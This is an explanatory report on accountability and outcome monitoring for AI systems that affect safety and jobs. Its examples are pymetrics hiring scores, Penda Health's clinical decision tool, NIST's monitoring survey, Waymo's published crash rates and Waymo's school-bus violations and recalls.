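# Accountability and outcome monitoring for AI systems that affect safety and employment

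## What accountability and outcome monitoring mean for a deployed AI system

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions that can injure people or deprive them of a living. Software now drives taxis, warns hospital staff about patients who may be getting sicker, screens job applicants and sets the pace of warehouse work. Accountability means that a named person or organisation has a duty to explain such a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. Outcome monitoring means measuring what happens to people after the decision, which is different from checking the software's output.

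A deployed AI system usually involves two organisations, a developer and a deployer, and often other people as well. The developer, called the "vendor" in American lawsuits and the "provider" in European law, builds and supplies the system. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses it in its own decisions. European law gives the developer and the deployer separate duties.

### One rejected application

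pymetrics was a developer of hiring software for large employers until another company bought it in 2022. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that its software scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The employer picks at least 50 of its current employees in a role as examples of success. pymetrics trains a model to tell those employees apart from random people in its database, using their results in online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. An applicant then plays 12 or 16 of the games and receives a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 is labeled "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications get this label, and the employer will probably reject them without anyone reviewing them.

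Several parties contributed to the applicant's rejection, and each can truthfully point to another. The developer chose the games, the training method and the standard cut-off. Somebody at the employer chose the 50 examples, which determined the kind of person the model favours. A manager decided how to use the label. Some clients preferred three colours to two labels and others wanted five tiers, but a manager who rejects everyone in the bottom tier has in effect set a cut-off. The recruiter saw a recommendation beside the applicant's name, and the average position drew 2,404 applications. Bommasani and colleagues had the developer's own records but still could not tell how hiring managers used the recommendations.

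### Accountability, liability and oversight

Much of the academic work on AI accountability starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) analyses in detail. Under this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a person, an organisation or the general public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges, and treats accountability as absent if any element is missing. An employer that sends a rejected applicant a clear explanation but has no procedure for reopening the case fails that test. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that explanation is necessary but not sufficient under Bovens's definition.

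When many people shape a decision, several of them may have to account for it. *Computer Says No* (2021) discusses a "networked account", in which different actors answer for different stages of a system's life. This describes the hiring chain well but does little to help an applicant who needs a single contact, so the definition above requires a named person or organisation.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm or make it good, is narrower than accountability because it is only one of the consequences an actor might face. A company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything, and a manager can lose a job over a decision for which no court would award damages. In the United States, a rejected applicant may sue over disparate impact, which is discrimination that can be shown by a practice's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing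 the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault in some discrimination cases.

Human oversight is a person's power to check, change or stop a decision, with the time and information to use it. Having enough time and information is the hardest condition to meet. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each resume. At that speed, 2,404 applications would take about 21 hours. For half a week's wages, an employer could perhaps get the full human review that Bommasani and colleagues call infeasible, but 31 seconds per resume might not allow much of a check.

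An employer may not pay for a better system because much of the harm falls on applicants, who have no part in its contract with the developer. The price of the software does not include the extra months that someone spends out of work. Economists call such a cost an externality, and their usual remedy is to place liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that present rules do this badly for AI systems that act in several steps. In its account, contracts split losses between developer and deployer and leave out the person harmed, while the employee who approved the final step faces liability and the designer of the faulty component does not. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests asking who could have prevented the harm beforehand and who has the resources to repair it afterwards. Blame alone is a poor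 guide because designers and operators could use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

In hiring, different parties have those abilities. The manager may be able to prevent some wrongful rejections cheaply by lowering the cut-off and paying for a few more interviews. The developer holds the records that show one employer after another rejecting the same person. The applicant bears the harm, while the employer, with thousands of other applicants, may never notice the loss of one good candidate.

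### What to measure

An output measure records what the system produced, such as a score or an alert. A process measure records what staff did with that output, for example how often they overrode it. An outcome measure records what happened to a person, such as whether they were injured, recovered or kept their job.

All three kinds of measure appear in a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for possible errors at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that at first drew a red alert, the most serious kind, fell from 45% to 35%. This output measure alone can't show whether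 care improved or clinicians were writing notes to satisfy the software. Use of the tool is a process measure. Clinicians had opened an earlier version in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. The study measured outcomes by asking patients on a follow-up call how they felt. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

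Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in the number of alerts. But the physicians were judging documents, and the study did not establish that patients recovered more often.

Any count of harms also needs an exposure, meaning the number of miles, patients or applicants it covers. Penda's staff reviewed a random sample of 100 uses of the earlier version, could rate 99 of them, and found no unsafe advice. Zero events in *n* independent cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is 3%. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so with the tool open in 60% of visits, a 3% rate would mean about 18 unsafe answers daily. The audit was a sensible reason to continue, but it could not have ruled out a rate that high.

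The rate of harm should then be compared with the rate without the AI system. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. If each position rejected 41.8% of its applicants and the decisions were independent, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 6,000. Bommasani and colleagues instead calculate a more precise benchmark from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of total rejection exceeded it for every number of applications they examined. When they ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment that sent fictitious resumes to 108 large American firms, assuming independence predicted the results well. The excess among pymetrics applicants therefore seems to come from one developer screening for many employers, although the two sets of jobs differed in other ways.

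Finally, accuracy can drift over time as the people, the setting or the software changes. A model trained on a firm's staff in 2019 may perform poorly on applicants in 2022. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in a newer language model at any time, but after a swap the published results describe an older system.

### Outcomes known only for those selected

Hiring has a measurement problem that better record-keeping at the employer cannot cure. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software and the recruiters between them select 100, and after a year 80 of the 100 are doing well. The employer sees a success rate of 80%. Here are two of the many situations that would produce it:

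| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hired, doing well | 80 | 80 |
| Hired, doing badly | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected, would have done well | 90 | 540 |
| Rejected, would have done badly | 810 | 360 |
| Good hires expected from a lottery among all 1,000 | 17 | 62 |

The selection is nearly five times as good as random selection in situation A, but barely better than random in situation B. The employer's records are identical in both because, in real life, the two rows about rejected applicants are blank. With only 100 places, many capable people are rejected in either situation, but nobody can tell which of them lost a place to one of the 20 who did badly.

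Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It gets worse if the developer trains the next version on the same 100 people, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a manager who demands more of Black applicants than of white ones. The manager hires fewer Black applicants, so the data contain fewer outcomes for them. But those hired met a higher standard, partly on qualities the data do not record, so an algorithm trained on their performance may rate Black applicants more favourably than the manager did.

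Li and colleagues tried to estimate the missing outcomes for applicants to professional jobs at a large American company, where they knew the results only for people who got an interview. First, they compared interviewed applicants whom an algorithm scored high with those it scored low. Second, they inferred results for the remaining applicants from interviewed applicants with similar resumes. Third, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners. Applicants whom strict screeners let through did no better than those whom lenient screeners let through, which suggests that the screeners were not spotting talent invisible on the resume. Based on the resume matching, 32% of a conventional algorithm's interview picks would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. The algorithm would also have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees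 from 9.4% to 4.2%.

The researchers propose an algorithm that explores by giving extra credit to applicants about whom it is uncertain. It selects some people for interviews whom a conventional algorithm would skip, which provides data on their outcomes. In the simulation, that version reached a 27% hiring rate with a Black and Hispanic share of 24.3%. All of these figures are limited because "success" means that the company hired the person, and the researchers had job performance ratings for only a small subset of hires.

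### From offline test to routine use

A developer can test a system offline, on stored records, before it affects anyone. The steps after that are best documented in medicine. The next step is silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, in which a fixed version of the system processes live cases but staff cannot see its results. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, one chest X-ray system in Britain's National Health Service began this way, so it could not delay a patient's care or influence a radiologist.

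Silent running tests a system on today's population instead of last year's, and on live data feeds with all their faults, but it cannot show how staff will react. *AI as an intervention* recommends it for measuring a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one that matters, and leaves effects on patients to prospective trials. An employer could also use it to start filling one of the blank rows, because if recruiters hire without seeing the scores, some people with low scores will get jobs and the employer can see how they perform.

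A pilot is a deployment limited in scale and time so that people can learn from it. Staff see the system's results, so the pilot also tests how they attend to them. Penda found that when the threshold for a red alert was too low, clinicians might begin to ignore alerts. In early testing, acknowledging one alert could set off another. Penda's teams kept changing the tool during the study's opening period, and its effect grew after the company began encouraging clinicians to use it. The later results therefore reflect both the software and the encouragement, and a clinic that buys only the software might see a smaller effect.

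Staged expansion adds sites with different patients or applicants, and staff who did not volunteer. In routine use, the system is the normal way of making decisions and has no planned end. Incentives may have changed by then. For example, a manager who cut reviewing staff because the pilot went well has a reason not to look for errors. The developer also releases new versions, and once everyone uses the system, the comparison group that supplied the benchmark no longer exists.

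*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore proposes a gate at each transition, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to roll back. Success in silent running would not by itself justify going live. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes similar gates. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of the research, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

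### NIST's survey of monitoring methods

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field in March 2026, under the number AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure delivers a consistent service
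- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and gives them good-quality results
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

The team drafted categories from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models, and presented them to practitioners at three workshops in April and May 2025. (The paper reports over 250 participants, though its attendance figures for the workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks and excerpts from a reading list that had grown to 87 papers. The resulting categories describe what specialists discuss, but the paper does not test which kinds of monitoring prevent harm. It deliberately focuses on the AI system and the components around it, mainly with generative AI in mind, and has no separate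 category for injuries or lost jobs.

Practitioners told NIST that they lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and agreed ways to set a performance baseline or decide how large a deviation should trigger action. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. The correct answers needed to check a live system arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. For example, an employer doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Drift is hard to detect, and following people for long enough to see slow effects is expensive. Companies have few incentives to report incidents and some reasons to hide them. Rao and colleagues list several open questions, including who should do the monitoring and who must act on the results.

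*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should lead post-deployment monitoring because the relevant information is spread across the supply chain. Companies that host AI models know which industries use them, application developers know what people use them for, and evidence of incidents and wider effects usually comes from observing the world outside that chain. "Interconnected" monitoring would link these records to each other and to specific remedies. A regulator could then see, for instance, that many firms use the same few systems to screen CVs, and check that screening for discrimination.

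Stein and colleagues recommend prioritising incident reports with a causal link to AI use, setting up voluntary and compulsory channels for information, starting to request particular data while building up the staff to analyse it, and supporting technical aids such as identifiers for AI agents. Accident investigation boards are a partly encouraging precedent, since they sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. User privacy and trade secrets limit what companies can share, and a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it. Stein and colleagues leave open who should pay for monitoring, and warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality.

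Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to explore using their investigative powers to obtain records from developers of hiring systems. These records can be used to track one applicant across many employers. pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, but the researchers acknowledge that their findings from those records may discourage other developers from doing the same.

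## Waymo: from test permits to a published crash rate

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. It develops the driving software and deploys it in a fleet it operates itself, so responsibility for the software's decisions isn't split between two firms. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Its competitors publish little or no such data, so outsiders can calculate a proper crash rate only for Waymo.

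### From safety drivers to fares

In California a robotaxi company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to put its cars on the road, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. In a letter to the commission, Waymo dates its entry into the commission's four programmes:

| Approved | Programme | Safety driver | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Drivered Pilot | Yes | No |
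| February 2022 | Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| November 2022 | Driverless Pilot | No | No |
| August 2023 | Driverless Deployment | No | Yes |

The commission let Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver before it let the company give free rides without one. The commission's last approval moved Waymo from a pilot to routine use, though the commission kept some control. In a letter, Waymo seeks approval to add a new vehicle, the Ojai, to its paid driverless fleet.

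Little crash data had been published at that point. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) analyses 6.1 million miles with trained operators, enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions but not in severe ones. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives a rate of 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot in San Francisco, against 15.5 for human-driven Uber cars. Waymo's rate is based on 14 crashes in 994,842 miles. That count is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 24 per million, so these data could not show whether Waymo's cars crashed more or less often than Uber's.

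They were more informative about Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. Its driverless pilot had 58.6 crashes per million miles, too many to attribute to chance, although robotaxi companies report minor scrapes that an Uber driver might not. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

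Waymo has to approve new software before any crash statistics for it exist, so it relies on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo describes the method on its safety hub, the web page where it also publishes its crash rates. The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and tests each candidate release against them. The tests cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. The safety case must support the conclusion that there is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Crash data from the road later provide a check on whether the process worked.

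Some of these tests compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company wanted a demanding standard because almost any system would pass a comparison with drivers at their worst. The published crash rates are compared with an easier benchmark, the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

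Waymo says it approves releases under internal guidelines, and that its safety case provides an independent analysis of whether the process is appropriate. The hub does not identify the executive or committee that approves releases, or who carries out the analysis. An injured person knows which company to hold responsible, but would need a court or a regulator to find out who at the company approved the release.

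### The federal crash reports

The count of Waymo's crashes comes from reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required operators of automated vehicles to report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. In each report, the operator fills in coded fields, such as the highest injury severity and whether an airbag deployed, and writes a narrative.

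Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one of these narratives. A Waymo car had stopped to yield during a left turn when the car behind moved forward and hit it. Both vehicles were damaged, one was towed, and the Waymo's passenger alleged a minor injury. Waymo counts such a crash as an injury crash in its published rates, regardless of who was at fault.

NHTSA designed the order to find defects and support recalls, and its data are awkward to use for crash rates. The order does not require companies to report mileage. Until an amendment took effect in June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. One crash can also produce several filings. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. About a quarter of the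 incidents were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving.

A company could also leave information out of its reports. NHTSA can investigate and penalise such omissions, and it reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to report fully on the pedestrian crash.

### Rebuilding the comparison

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Multiplying the benchmark rate by those miles gives the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. For serious-injury crashes, this is 0.21 × 271.3, or about 57. Waymo's own rate of 0.01 gives 2.7, but a rate with one significant digit is too imprecise for such a small count. Waymo also publishes the unrounded percentage (94.82% fewer) and the difference (55 fewer crashes), which together imply 58 expected crashes and 3 observed.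 The city figures also total three, with one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

| Outcome | Benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | −82% |

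Three is a small number, so another 271 million miles of identical driving might produce one serious crash or six. Waymo calculates its confidence interval with a method called "Poisson exact", which finds the true rates that could plausibly have led to a count of three. The fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time if the long-run average over this distance were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if the average were 0.6. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. If such intervals were calculated for many fleets, at least 95% of them would contain the true rate.

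Against 58 expected crashes, this interval means a reduction of 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Waymo's count is so far below the benchmark that chance is not a plausible explanation. But the interval accounts only for chance, and any error in the benchmark would add to the uncertainty.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these made up almost half of their injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance in that study's smaller sample.

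### The adjustments to the benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. This usually raises the benchmark, because dense streets have more crashes per mile. The effect is easiest to see in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area including Oakland, have a human rate of 1.27. Waymo's figure includes a correction for unreported crashes, but without it the figure would still be about 4.6. Waymo's weighting seems reasonable, because its cars drove mainly in the city itself. Still, the choice of area matters a lot to the 90% reduction in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues' figures, which use the lower benchmark and their own count of Waymo's injury crashes,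 give a reduction of 76%.

Waymo corrects for unreported crashes only in the "any injury" category. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported count by 0.68 to estimate the total. Without this correction, the expected count falls from 1,024 to 696, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the figure. Leaving the serious-injury and airbag categories uncorrected probably understates Waymo's advantage in them.

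Waymo also excludes freeway crashes and miles from the human data. Freeway crashes made up 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, but Waymo's cars made no driverless trips on freeways in those years. The exclusion makes the comparison fairer, but the results apply only to surface streets and not to the freeway driving that the next section covers.

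A less obvious mistake is to use different units for the human and robotaxi crash rates. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, and official mileage covers all vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it looks twice as bad if the analyst counts crashes for humans and vehicles for robotaxis. Waymo counts vehicles for both.

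The hub doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, a study on Waymo's website, estimates the effect of adjusting for it. Waymo's fleet drives a larger share of its miles late at night than human drivers do. Crash rates are higher then, so the omission probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison. With a benchmark adjusted for both location and time, the study still found 90% fewer serious or fatal crashes, with an interval from 78% to 100%.

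### Who checks the company's figures

Waymo's researchers developed the benchmark, and the company decides which outcomes to display. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that it refocused the hub on the most severe outcomes in June 2025. Figures for minor collisions can still be downloaded. Waymo answers concerns about its role by pointing to peer review and open data. The methods come from papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles.

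Anyone can download the miles for each city, the federal report number and outcome category of every crash, and the geographic data behind the weighting. An outsider can then repeat the calculation, challenge how a particular crash was classified, or use another benchmark. The miles are harder to check because no national rule requires companies to report them. The serious-injury category also depends on police reports that Waymo requests. If a report does not arrive before publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". Because the total is only three serious crashes, one or two missing reports would change it noticeably, although even ten would be far below 58.

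The best outside check so far is a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They avoided the correction for unreported crashes by reading the crash narratives and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no costly sensors or company name on it. Two of the three authors had to agree. They classed only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies as definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, a reduction close to Waymo's own figure.

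The result was weaker in San Francisco, at 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason, and the study's data support this. Injury crashes made up more than half of the recorded crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco but under a third in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor collisions.

This check is only partly independent. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage data, and two of them had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist of good practice for such studies. But they made their own judgements about the crashes and chose a different benchmark, so the agreement on injuries is still useful evidence.

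Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in a headline, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating average drivers does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with average drivers shows the technology's effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. It does offer one tougher comparison, with drivers of recent car models, which are safer than older ones. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these drivers in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles.

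Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all robotaxi companies. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving a human driver. The figure for occupied driverless cars alone was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

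Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. A rough calculation supports Waymo's reply. If its injury crashes rose in the proportion that Jang found for occupied cars, they would go from 183 to about 285. That would still be 59% below the human benchmark before its correction for unreported crashes.

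The more serious weakness is in future monitoring. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues call reading every narrative by hand unsustainable. Jang used a language model instead, but its classifications tended to follow the operator's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Narratives also omit details. Of 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, the model classed 20 as too minor for the police, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the airbag.

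Waymo's headline figures pool every version of its software, so years of good driving could mask a bad release. The company says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, which is true of serious injuries but less so of minor ones. According to Quartz (2026), the total stood at just over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. At Waymo's average rates, that distance should produce about 34 injury crashes and less than one serious crash. If a new release doubled both rates, a quarterly report would show about 67 injury crashes and one serious crash. The increase in injury crashes would be hard to miss, but one serious crash would look normal. Neither count would reveal dangerous driving that hits nobody, such as the school bus violations described in the next section.

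### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. It says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The figure comes from the same 3/*n* rule that set the limit on Penda's audit of 100 uses. Americans had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles.

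Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its record includes a death. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, a website for lawyers and people affected by crashes, dates the first fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo, in San Francisco, to 19 January 2025. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles.

RAND's benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo, because it counts deaths instead of vehicles and includes freeways and country roads. The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. The study covered only 50 million of Waymo's miles, over which 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected, so its finding of none meant very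 little.

Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, so its total of three means the company has counted at most three fatal crashes. If there was exactly one, the 95% interval extends to 5.6 and just excludes six. If there were two, it extends to 7.2, and the record no longer rules out the human rate. The conclusion could therefore depend on a single crash, perhaps one in which the Waymo was stationary. The much larger drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, provided that deaths tend to fall when serious injuries do.

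If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, more miles could soon show it. If their true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human benchmark, the interval would exclude the benchmark about nine times in ten after 400 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that distance in early 2027. If the fleet were only 20% safer, it would need about 8 billion miles to have a reasonable chance of showing the difference, or about 40 years at the same pace.

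## Waymo: school buses, freeway work zones and a recall under review

Between August 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Neither Waymo nor its regulators have reported a collision in any of these incidents, so Waymo's crash rates do not include them. The incidents led to two federal recalls, an investigation into whether the first recall worked, and a ban from California's freeways.

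### A faulty software release

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, swings out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped at a bus displaying these signals, and then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video, and the media coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done this before.

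Austin's school district had better evidence because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the cameras filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, and the citations went to Waymo as the registered owner. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

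Waymo found that the cause was a conflict between stopping for school buses and staying out of their way. Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, a Waymo that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and pull away to clear the path.

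Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's own chronology. Its field monitoring detected a first case on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee approved an update outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

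Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, but the cameras then filmed five more violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during bus hours, a little over eight hours a day. Waymo refused to suspend service. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, and the rollout continued until 17 November. Those five violations therefore show that Waymo gave its assurance too early, but not whether the finished update worked.

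There was already reason to doubt that one update would be enough. Waymo traced 12 citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September. Austin alone had 19 violations, so at least seven were not among those citations and may have had another cause. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

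### A wrong answer from remote assistance

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations in total.

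The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, has published details of one of these. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin came upon a school bus picking up students on the opposite side of the road and stopped. Three human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo then sent a question to remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but do not drive them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

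The car behaved correctly until a human agent gave it wrong information. Waymo's November update was meant to stop the software from pulling away on its own, so it would not have prevented this incident. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not cover what the agent could see or how long the agent had to look, the two conditions for useful human oversight. If the agent had a poor camera view, retraining the agent would do little, and a better remedy might be a rule that the car must stay stopped whenever it detects a possible stop arm.

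The number of other violations that involved remote assistance is not public. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance during each incident. The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

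### What the recall query can establish

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. According to Claims Journal, the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

A recall query is an investigation, and opening one does not establish that the fix failed. The investigation could lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, or it could find that the update fixed the defect Waymo described and that the later violations had other causes, such as the wrong answer on 12 January. What Waymo has to repair depends on which of these is true.

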